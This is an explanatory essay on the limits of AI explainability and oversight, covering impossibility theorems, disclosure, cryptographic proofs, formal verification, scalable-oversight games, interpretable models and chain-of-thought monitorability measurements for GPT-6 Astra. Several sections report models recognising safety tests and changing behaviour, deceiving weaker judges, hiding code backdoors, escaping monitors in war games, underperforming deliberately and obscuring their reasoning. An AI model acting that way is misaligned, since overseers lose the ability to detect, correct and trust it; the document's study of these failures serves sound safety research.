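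Allowing some mistakes doesn't help much. If a policy is chosen at random by tossing a coin for each of the 1,024 forms, any particular explanation will agree with it on about half of them, and the chance of agreement on three-quarters or more is below 2^-184. Even with 2^101 explanations to choose from, the chance that any of them does so well is below 2^-83. Rao states this result for explanations almost as long as the full list of answers, which is too strong, because a program slightly over 900 bits long could list the answers to 900 forms and get all of those right. His proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the list, so it covers the 100-bit case.

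But legislatures do not choose benefit rules at random. "Approve anyone who answers yes to questions 1 and 4" exactly describes a policy, and a suitable programming language could express it in well under 100 bits.

### Errors on forms that nobody sends in

Suppose a two-line rule matches the office's model on 1,000 of the 1,024 possible forms. The other 24 all describe people who had both a job and a business, and last year these forms made up 3 in every 10,000 claims. The rule therefore predicted the model's answer on 99.97% of last year's claims, even though it fails on some forms, as the theorem requires. Now suppose the legislature opens the scheme to people whose businesses have closed, and those 24 forms rise to 12% of claims. The rule then mispredicts the model's answer on all of those claims, although neither the rule nor the model has changed.

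An essay on Rao's work, *The Explainability Trilemma*, uses the example of a model that reads retinal scans. A simple explanation might match the model on every scan a clinic will ever see and differ only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. The essay recommends recording which inputs an explanation is meant to cover and watching for inputs outside that range. An auditor could do this without understanding the model, by counting how often the explanation and the model disagree on recent cases.

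Rao himself proves a related result. If a model takes 1,000 measurements but real cases vary in only about ten independent ways, the length of a good explanation depends on the ten rather than the 1,000. His method divides the range of real cases into small boxes and gives one answer for each box. Dividing each of the ten kinds of variation into ten parts produces 10^10 boxes, whereas dividing each of the 1,000 measurements that way would produce 10^1000. The result makes a usable explanation possible but does not provide one, because nobody can read ten billion answers.

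An explanation that covers only claims like the cook's can be much shorter. It may be all she needs, but it is less useful to a legislator who wants to know how the model treats everyone.

### What the theorems mean for regulators

Rao applies the argument to law in his Regulatory Impossibility Theorem. He concludes that no regulatory framework can allow unrestricted AI capabilities and also guarantee that explanations are simple enough for people to understand and have negligible error. Regulators must restrict the models, tolerate some error or accept explanations that people can't follow.

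The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the proof measures capability by description length. A chess program that searches every possible line of play needs only a few pages of code and would play perfectly, given enough time, while a table of a trillion random digits has an enormous description length and can't do anything. The proof also concerns worst-case error, so one strange input is enough to break the guarantee. If the model's output is yes or no, the explanation is wrong about that input. But if the output is a probability, an explanation that gives 71% where the model gives 70.9% also counts as a mismatch, though few regulators would object to so small a difference.

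Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain a contradiction, because it calls for high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. However, the Act requires sufficient transparency, and an explanation with a known error rate on the cases an office receives could meet that standard. His argument would be a strong objection to a law that demanded a simple and complete explanation of everything a model might do.

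The theorems also provide little information about trained models in particular. The weights file sets an upper limit on a model's description length, but a much shorter program might do the same thing, and no general method can find the shortest one. Developers train models on data full of regularities, so a trained model is unlikely to resemble a coin-toss policy. Nobody knows how much of a frontier model's behaviour a short explanation could capture. An office would need experiments to determine how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model instead.

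Rao's definition also does not fully capture what people want from an explanation. A few lines of code can generate numbers that nobody can predict without running the code, so a short description may still be hard to use. An explanation can also predict every output but give the wrong reason. If everyone in one district happened to earn too little to qualify, the rule "refuse people from that district" might match the model's answers there perfectly, even though those answers were based on earnings.

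### Where disclosure stops working

Tony Rost, who runs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI, objects more broadly to relying on transparency. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works when a company is hiding something outsiders could understand, but fails when the system is far more capable than its overseer.

Rost's simplest case is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and which is barely more accurate than untrained volunteers. A statistician could easily assess it if trade-secret law didn't prevent access, so forced disclosure would solve most of the problem. His hardest case is frontier models. He cites research in which models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. He argues that an evaluator with the weights and training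 logs might still be unable to tell what such a model would do in ordinary use.

In a companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Rost traces the difficulty to the assumption, rarely stated in theories of government, that overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee. People rely on experts they can't follow, but rival experts criticise one another, and outsiders can use their disagreements to learn whom to trust. Rost thinks frontier models have no comparable community of peers. This seems too pessimistic, since several developers now make models of similar ability and an overseer could have one model criticise another's work. Models trained on similar data may share mistakes, though, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

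Rost's comparison of existing arrangements doesn't settle whether capability is the cause. He rated each arrangement on six criteria, including legitimacy and accountability, and counted how many were strained or failing.

| Arrangement | Criteria strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | 3 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
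| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The medical devices are more sophisticated than COMPAS, but their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can demand evidence and order recalls. The voluntary commitments would have no outside enforcer even if the models were simple. Rost made all the ratings himself, acknowledges that he can't separate capability from institutional quality, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

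Disclosure can't solve everything, but the capability gap isn't always the reason. When a developer writes its own safety standards and judges its own compliance, there is no forum in Bovens's sense, but a legislature can create one. When a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the results are misleading. But giving a regulator the weights doesn't change the model, and the regulator could run it on real past cases that are harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

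Rost's prediction supports this reading. He expects a powerful protein-folding program to remain governable through disclosure because it doesn't react to its overseers. He expects a less capable system to resist such governance if it does react to them. On that view, the main threat to disclosure is strategic behaviour, which a capability gap makes harder to detect but doesn't cause.

Some oversight needs no understanding of the system. A regulator can order a company to switch off a machine that neither of them can explain. The FDA also lets makers of adaptive devices agree in advance on which changes they can make without a new review. Its staff then need to check whether a change falls within the agreed limits, which is easier than assessing every new version from the beginning.

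### Proving that an office followed its rule

A tax authority has good reason to keep secret how it chooses people to audit, because evaders would exploit the method. But a taxpayer who is chosen may reasonably wonder whether an official singled her out. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) proposes using cryptography to give her evidence of whether that happened without publishing the method.

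Before the tax year begins, the authority feeds its selection program and a long random number into a function that returns a short string of characters. It publishes this string, called a commitment. Nobody can feasibly work out the program from the string, and the authority can't feasibly find a different program that matches it.

After running the program on a tax return, the authority issues its decision with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that anyone can check by computer. The proof shows that the committed program gives that decision for that return, and it reveals nothing else about the program. If an official had used a different program, the authority would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof. A court could later demand the program and confirm that it matches the published string.

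In Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms*, a summary of the research, Kroll presents such proofs as evidence that courts and other overseers can use after the fact. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to secret surveillance actions and prove that they acted consistently. Its designers found that it ran efficiently at the scale of the US federal judiciary.

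This is a very strict form of procedural review. A valid proof shows that the authority applied the rule it had committed to, but not that the rule was lawful or the data accurate. Colorado's benefits system could have issued valid proofs that it had applied the rule that wrongly denied Medicaid to cancer patients. If an office used an AI model, the program it committed to would include the model's weights. The cook could confirm that the office had used the same version for her as for everyone else, but would learn nothing about the reasons for the decision.

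Kroll argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, and that the people who build systems should also be able to say which alternatives they rejected and why. His example is a lender whose model learns that well-dressed people tend to repay their loans. Its predictions might be accurate until applicants learned to dress well to get a loan. He thinks reviewers should reject the model because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy.

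To do that, however, the reviewers must know that the model relies on clothing. This is easy to discover if clothing is a column in a spreadsheet, and much harder if the input to a frontier model is a video interview. Measuring results can replace some understanding, but it is less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the system.

Kroll also distinguishes between whether a system meets its specification (the statement of what it must do) and whether the specification is right. Computers have recently become much better at checking the first.

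### Proofs that nobody has to follow

In formal verification, someone writes a specification in a logical language, and a person or an AI then writes a proof that the system meets it. A proof checker, a fairly small program, tests whether every step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann thinks this suits AI well. He points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

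Mathematicians developed machine checking partly for proofs that are hard to check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of computer calculations. Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked version of about 60,000 lines in 2005, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof, in the language Lean. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, had set out to test what the company's AI model, Claude, could do with the task.

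People can accept Fermat's Last Theorem on the basis of a Lean proof they haven't read, as long as someone has checked the statement it proves. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the Lean statement meant something slightly different, the proof could be valid without proving the theorem. The statement is short, so a mathematician can check it far more easily than the proof.

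Specifications for software usually need more conditions. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes an early success, CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into instructions a processor can run. Its specification requires the translated program to behave as the original would, and stating that precisely takes a formal definition of what C programs do.

A proof that a compiler is correct can cover every program that someone might want to translate, which testing could never do. But the proof doesn't show that the original program is correct. If the programmer made a mistake, the compiler will translate it faithfully.

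These proofs are consistent with Rao's theorems. An explanation in Rao's sense has to reproduce everything a model does, whereas a specification can cover a single property, so it can be one line long even if the program has a million lines. This is also the most favourable case for Caputo's hope that the effort of oversight can grow more slowly than complexity.

At the benefits office, programmers could prove that the software never refuses a claimant for low earnings if her recorded earnings exceed the required minimum. They couldn't prove that it correctly decides whether the cook quit. That would take a formal definition of quitting that settles which of two conflicting statements to believe, and no legislature has written one. If the programmers invented a definition, the proof would guarantee only that the software applied it, even if the definition was bad.

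A clear statement of what to check can also help when the checker is a language model. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models on a monitoring task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. The models averaged 60.9% on its easiest version, but they reached at least 99.7% once told what to compare. Without that instruction, more capable models didn't do noticeably better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large difference.

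### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

Much of what people ask frontier AI to do has no formal specification. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that might let a weaker overseer judge a stronger system anyway. One method is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's errors. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a mathematical result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which both the debaters and the judge need only a feasible amount of computation.

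Experiments give debate some support. Earlier studies reviewed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) found that judges are less accurate when they hear from a single model that argues for the wrong answer half the time than when they hear a debate. With human participants, many of the mistakes occurred because the single adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The paper therefore proposes that people ignore how persuasive a model is and accept its answer only if it passes checks that let false claims through at no more than a known rate. If each check lets a false claim through at most half the time and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty of them.

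In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini". In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer through conversation. In Debate, a judge picks the correct answer after hearing two debaters. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

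The researchers rated players on the Elo scale used in chess. If a Houdini's rating at a game is 400 points above the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(400/400)), or about 9%. They also took a rating of each model's general ability from a website where people compare chatbots, and measured how skill in each role rose with general ability. In their mathematical model, skill stays flat until a player is capable enough to understand the game, then rises, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps.

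In Debate, greater capability helped judges but barely helped debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped the Houdinis more than the Guards, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Each smaller step is more likely to succeed, but all of them have to. If three steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 51%. The figures below assume the best number of steps for each game.

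| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate does much worse than it appears to, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Success generally falls further as the gap widens. If a single failure is permanent, the risk also grows with repetition. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of getting through seven rounds without one is below half.

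The percentages come from fitted curves, not from direct trials of the whole chain. The players were models such as GPT-4o, which are far behind current ones, acting out roles in simplified games. The estimates therefore poorly predict how often anyone would catch a current frontier model. They are better evidence that task design affects how much an overseer's lower capability weakens oversight.

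*FormalJudge* (2026) describes a later experiment that supports the same conclusion. It used models with between 7 billion and 72 billion weights, both as agents that might deceive and as judges of those agents. Ordinary language-model judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help, because the larger agents' false accounts were coherent. With formal checks, even the smallest judge did well against the largest agents. Such checks should work best on claims that a log can confirm or refute, such as whether an agent ran a test it reported, and should help much less in judging whether its advice was wise.

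*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in October 2026 there was still no documented case of a frontier developer using these scalable oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

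## Experiments with predictive models and the people who review them

A benefits office worried about an opaque model could switch to a readable one, or keep the opaque one and give its staff explanations. Unlike Rao's theorems, experiments can show the advantages and drawbacks of each choice on real claims. Most of the experiments involve predictive models, which use a row of data to estimate a single outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan.

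### What readable models cost in accuracy

The best-known argument for readable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018). She calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity, at least when the data come in columns with a clear meaning, such as age or income.

Her main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules produced an alternative from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS and the list have similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Long forms are also prone to typing errors.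 If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

COMPAS is a weak baseline, though, because experts designed it by hand instead of training it on data. Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods predict reoffending no more accurately than readable ones, which is more important evidence.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this happens so often. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Breiman still thought accurate models generally had to be complicated. Rudin replies that if there are many good models, some are probably simple.

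Her explanation depends on noise. Two defendants with the same age and record may behave differently, so a model that uses only age and record can't be right about both. When outcomes are noisy in this way, many of the fine distinctions a complicated model draws from past cases are accidents that won't recur, and a simpler model loses little by leaving them out. Suppose a good model is a wavy curve, and every curve within a certain distance of it predicts about as well. If that distance is greater than the height of the waves, a smooth curve can predict about as well too.

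A good simple model is therefore likely to exist, but somebody still has to find it. Breiman's 1984 decision-tree program used shortcuts that could miss the best trees, whereas current programs can find small, accurate ones within minutes. Searching for a simple model can even improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complicated methods did no better than a simple formula. Because the power company's engineers could understand the formula, they were able to point out problems in the data.

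Other comparisons have found that readable models predict less well than black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested four types of black box against a readable model that fits a curve to each input and adds up the results. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, and the readable model had 0.900.

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks cases. Here, it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the black boxes would put 83 in the wrong order and the readable model would put 100 in the wrong order.

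The practical effect depends on the score at which an office flags a claim. Suppose an office looking for fraud is willing to flag 10% of honest claims by mistake. If the scores for honest and fraudulent claims form two bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.917 would catch about 75% of the frauds, and the readable model, with an AUC of 0.900, would catch about 70%. The readable model would miss about 50 more of every 1,000 fraudulent claims.

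Selbæk and Hammer think their result is some evidence against Rudin's view but doesn't settle the dispute, partly because people can also value a model they can audit and contest. The result may not contradict her theory. Their data included spam emails and speech sounds, where the right answer is seldom in doubt, and she expects simple models to do as well as complex ones only when the data are very noisy. Their readable model also couldn't take account of combinations of inputs, which a small decision tree can.

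In other studies, the difference in accuracy between readable models and black boxes varies with the task. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a readable model for heart disease had an AUC of 0.843, and black boxes had AUCs between 0.843 and 0.844. But across the thirty datasets in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026), rule-based models were significantly less accurate than the best black boxes.

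A modest increase in average cost can also come mainly from a few cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested readable rules for decisions about kidneys from deceased donors and found that the average cost of decisions was 9.1% higher with the rules than with a black box. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from difficult cases that made up 14.2% of the kidneys. Where this pattern holds, an office could apply readable rules to the easy cases and save its experts' time for the rest.

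Public bodies can rarely act on every prediction, so they often care most about the highest-ranked cases. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained models on two public datasets. One covered 1,044 Portuguese students, some of whom would fail and might need tutoring. The other covered 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, where tax assessors might want to inspect the expensive ones. They assumed there was only enough money to tutor or inspect a quarter of the students or houses.

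| | Best black box | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students: correct predictions | 89% | 88% |
| Students: share of the top quarter who failed | 77% | 77% |
| Houses: correct predictions | 89% | 88% |
| Houses: share of the top quarter that were expensive | 85% | 78% |

The models have almost the same overall accuracy, but even a dummy model that ignored the data got 75% of the houses right. Assessors who could visit 250 of every 1,000 houses would notice a difference, because the black box would send them to an additional 17 or 18 expensive houses.

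Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate readable alternatives are. But a company that sells black boxes has little reason to build a strong alternative, and Rudin warns against comparing a 1984 algorithm with a 2018 one. The choice of measure also matters, as the example of the houses shows. These reports would be much more useful if an independent auditor chose both the alternative and the measure. Where the readable model is less accurate, as it may be in medicine, Babic and Cohen (2023) want decision-makers to face the trade-off openly instead of relying on explanations of black boxes, which they call "fool's gold".

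### Why language models are a different case

These comparisons don't settle the question for language models. Each study had a readable model that could attempt the same task as the black box, but nobody has a readable model that can study a claimant's letter, question her employer and write a decision. Rudin's theory gives no reason to expect one, because she regards language and vision as problems with little noise. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both fields.

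An office can sometimes separate reading documents from deciding claims. A language model could copy the cook's earnings and dates of employment from her documents into a table, and the office could then decide the claim by applying a readable rule. She could check both the entries and the rule. This would work well for her earnings but much less well for the dispute about whether she quit, because a language model that enters "quit" in the table has in effect decided the case.

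### Whether explanations help people catch errors

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance to include accepting incorrect output from an AI system. Designers try to reduce over-reliance mainly by prompting people to weigh the evidence themselves, or by helping them understand the system and its reliability, often through explanations.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing how a model works helps the people using it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. In the first two, the researchers randomly varied whether the model used two or eight facts about each flat, and whether participants saw its formula or only its prediction. The researchers chose flats for which the two-fact and eight-fact models gave almost identical predictions,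 so that only the presentation differed. A further group had no model.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow it more closely when it was right. The researchers then showed everyone an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who saw only the prediction. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, those who saw the formula again made worse estimates, and the people with no model made the best estimates.

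The second experiment produced the same pattern with lower prices. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting errors. In the fourth, the formula again made people worse at correcting errors, except for those warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the details of the formula distracted people from the flat itself.

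An office could copy both remedies. Nevada's reviewers could write down a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation, though they probably couldn't do this in five minutes. Software could also flag unusual claims, but only if its designers had a way to recognise them.

The participants were laypeople using one simple formula, and professionals might do better. Bell and colleagues recruited people with more relevant experience, 168 who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. They were no better at predicting the outputs of readable models than those of black boxes, and they found the readable models more confusing. When shown a decision tree, they often chose the top factor as the most important even when it wasn't. Some had misunderstood that question, so the result on predicting outputs is more reliable.

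These findings are awkward for Rudin's position, because the flat-pricing formula was the model itself, and even this perfectly accurate explanation didn't help people catch errors. Rudin distrusts explanations of black boxes because they usually come from a second model, which can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that the scores might reflect only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

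Being able to read the model did help the researchers. They could see from the $350,000 it added per bathroom where it would fail, and they designed the three-bathroom flat accordingly. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor with a week to look for a model's weaknesses is in much the same position as those researchers, while a caseworker with a queue of claims is closer to the participants. Readable models may therefore be more useful to auditors than to the staff who work with them.

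Explanations of black boxes have done little better in other studies. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People who received AI advice with an explanation outperformed people who received no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people who received the advice alone by only 0.09, roughly enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to the 54th. That difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. No type of explanation worked significantly better than the others.

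Haag's figures measure overall performance, so they could hide an improvement in catching errors if people also rejected more good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports responses to wrong and correct advice separately. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not significant. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate decisions by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, so the gain must have come from people accepting correct advice more often. That is useful, but people still missed about 60% of the model's errors.

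Adding a person does not reliably improve on the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The paper argues that this result arose because researchers paid too little attention to human learning. Even so, an office can't assume that its reviewers catch the model's errors, and would have to measure how many they catch.

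### Proven results without a known mechanism

If explanations help reviewers so little, overseers might ask only for good results. The philosopher Alex London defended this approach for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is still uncertain. London adds that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so a plausible account of why a treatment should work can be a worse guide than evidence that it does. He would judge a diagnostic model the same way, by testing its accuracy for a particular purpose.

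A more general version of this view, which philosophers call reliabilism, holds that people can justifiably trust a process that usually gives correct results, even if they don't know how it works. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, apply it to astronomy, where nobody can inspect the object to see whether the picture is right. They would trust an opaque algorithm only where other methods independently check its results. In a benefits office, examiners could provide such a check by reviewing a sample of claims blind.

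Past results reliably predict future performance only if conditions stay much the same. Aspirin is the same chemical every year, but a supplier may retrain a model several times a year, and applicants may learn what raises their scores. Rudin describes a neural network that used the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's body. Such a model could do well in tests and then fail when a hospital bought new equipment. Predicting that failure would require knowing about the shortcut, not just the test results.

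London's approach also requires a measurable outcome. A drug trial can count heart attacks, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and an office that wrongly refuses a claimant may not hear from her again. The risk of rare disasters is even harder to measure. If a system runs n times without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show that a model causes a serious accident in fewer than one in a million uses, testers would need about three million accident-free uses under realistic conditions, and they might have to start again after an update.

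A diagnostic tool can meet both requirements if it has one task, the patients and equipment stay similar, and doctors can later confirm the diagnosis. A frontier model with thousands of uses can meet them for some, such as routine benefit claims that examiners can recheck, but its record on those claims would be poor evidence of what it might do elsewhere.

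## Measurements of how readable frontier AI reasoning is

Testers can't try a frontier model on everything people will ask of it, so developers also want to know how it reaches its answers. Since 2024 they have relied mainly on its chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the chain of thought for signs that the model is cheating, lying or exceeding its instructions. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect such misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought and actions.

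### Why models write out their reasoning

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer before it. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model can't solve it in one pass. It can still solve the problem by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back on the next pass, as people do in long multiplication.

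As a simplification, suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer does one step. A problem with 3,000 consecutive steps then takes at least 30 passes, so the model must write about 30 tokens on the way to the answer, and an observer can read them. A problem with 80 steps fits in one pass, so the model may write no intermediate tokens.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this limit as one of two reasons for reading the chain of thought. The other is that models were bad at leaving information out of it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, adds a reason based on how models are trained. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. If they reward only the result and never judge the reasoning, he explains, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions when it writes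 out its reasoning. OpenAI therefore hid the chain of thought from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make the text presentable.

Early results were encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model look for cheating by another on coding tasks. Reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. It worked even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it was checking. Weaker overseers usually lost the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, but the stronger player in those games did not have to show its reasoning.

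In July 2025 about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations warned that AI reasoning might not stay readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called this readability a "new and fragile opportunity". Korbak has listed four threats to it. The text could drift away from plain English, developers could train models to produce reasoning that looks good, training on other outputs could change the reasoning indirectly, and new designs could move the reasoning out of text altogether. According to the technology news site TNW (2026), the researchers asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

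### Five conditions for a useful chain of thought

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions that must all hold for an overseer to rely on a model's chain of thought, and propose something developers should disclose for each. They chose the disclosures from 21 candidates using their own scores for usefulness and practicality, so the exact choice is debatable, but the conditions are a good guide to what can go wrong.

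Testers need to check that the reasoning text exists and that the model needs it, because a model can write out its reasoning without depending on it. Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw text and to the relevant details of the model's design. Testers can also stop the model from writing and see how hard a problem it can still solve. A related measure, opaque serial depth, is the longest computation a model can do without producing a step people can interpret. In the example above, it is 100 steps.

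To measure whether people can read the reasoning, researchers have a language model rate the text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), after checking the model's ratings against human ones. The rating covers only readability, so a clear but false account can score 4.

**It is faithful, meaning it reflects the computation behind the answer.** Suppose testers take 100 files like the cook's and add a note that a supervisor thinks the claimant quit. The model refuses 50 of the claims, up from 30 without the note. The note accounts for about 20 of the 50 refusals, so if the reasoning is faithful, it should mention the note in about that many. But the testers can't tell which 20, so they can only check whether the note comes up often enough.

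This kind of test catches explanations that a model makes up to fit an answer it has already reached. It can miss reasoning that the model doesn't use, so testers also delete or change steps to see whether the answer changes. A model could also store information in its exact choice of words. To check for that, testers reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from all three kinds of test, because no single one catches every failure.

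**A monitor that reads the reasoning catches harmful behaviour.** The proposed figure is the share of harmful acts that a monitor misses. False alarms matter too, so OpenAI uses a score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. The score multiplies the share of misbehaviour caught by the share of good behaviour cleared. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

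A monitor that scores well can still leave people with many false flags to review. If one run in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, and the monitor catches 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a million runs will produce 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones.

**The chain of thought adds information to what the actions show.** Testers measure this by comparing a monitor that sees only the model's actions, one that sees only its chain of thought, and one that sees both. The actions are usually enough to detect a destructive act, such as deleting a database. They are much less useful for detecting whether a model did badly on purpose, because a deliberate failure can look exactly like an accidental one.

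### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it was the most capable model the company had broadly released and behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was substantially harder to monitor.

Press reports said Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the text through the same layers several times before it writes each token. Each extra pass adds hidden steps. If the 100-layer model in the example made two passes per token, it could do 200 steps between tokens and would need about 15 tokens instead of 30. With 30 passes per token, it could solve the whole problem without writing any intermediate steps.

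Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this design. Pachocki said in response to the reports that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the extra depth could at most have roughly halved the amount a model must write to solve such a problem, compared with GPT-4.

Both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found large differences between Astra and Sol.

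| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought that followed an instruction about their form or content (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in the Institute's own test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning (the Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI's test measures how well a model can control its chain of thought when given instructions such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase letters. The figures are for texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The older GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning at will could leave out what a monitor needs, though this ability isn't evidence of concealment. The Institute's maths figures show the length of problem that each model solves half the time. The Institute cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high because some of the problems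 could have been in the training data.

In OpenAI's ordinary monitoring tests, a monitor answered questions about what a model had done, and the model had no reason to hide anything. On average, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's for most lengths. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions also did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths, but one that saw only actions did better with Astra.

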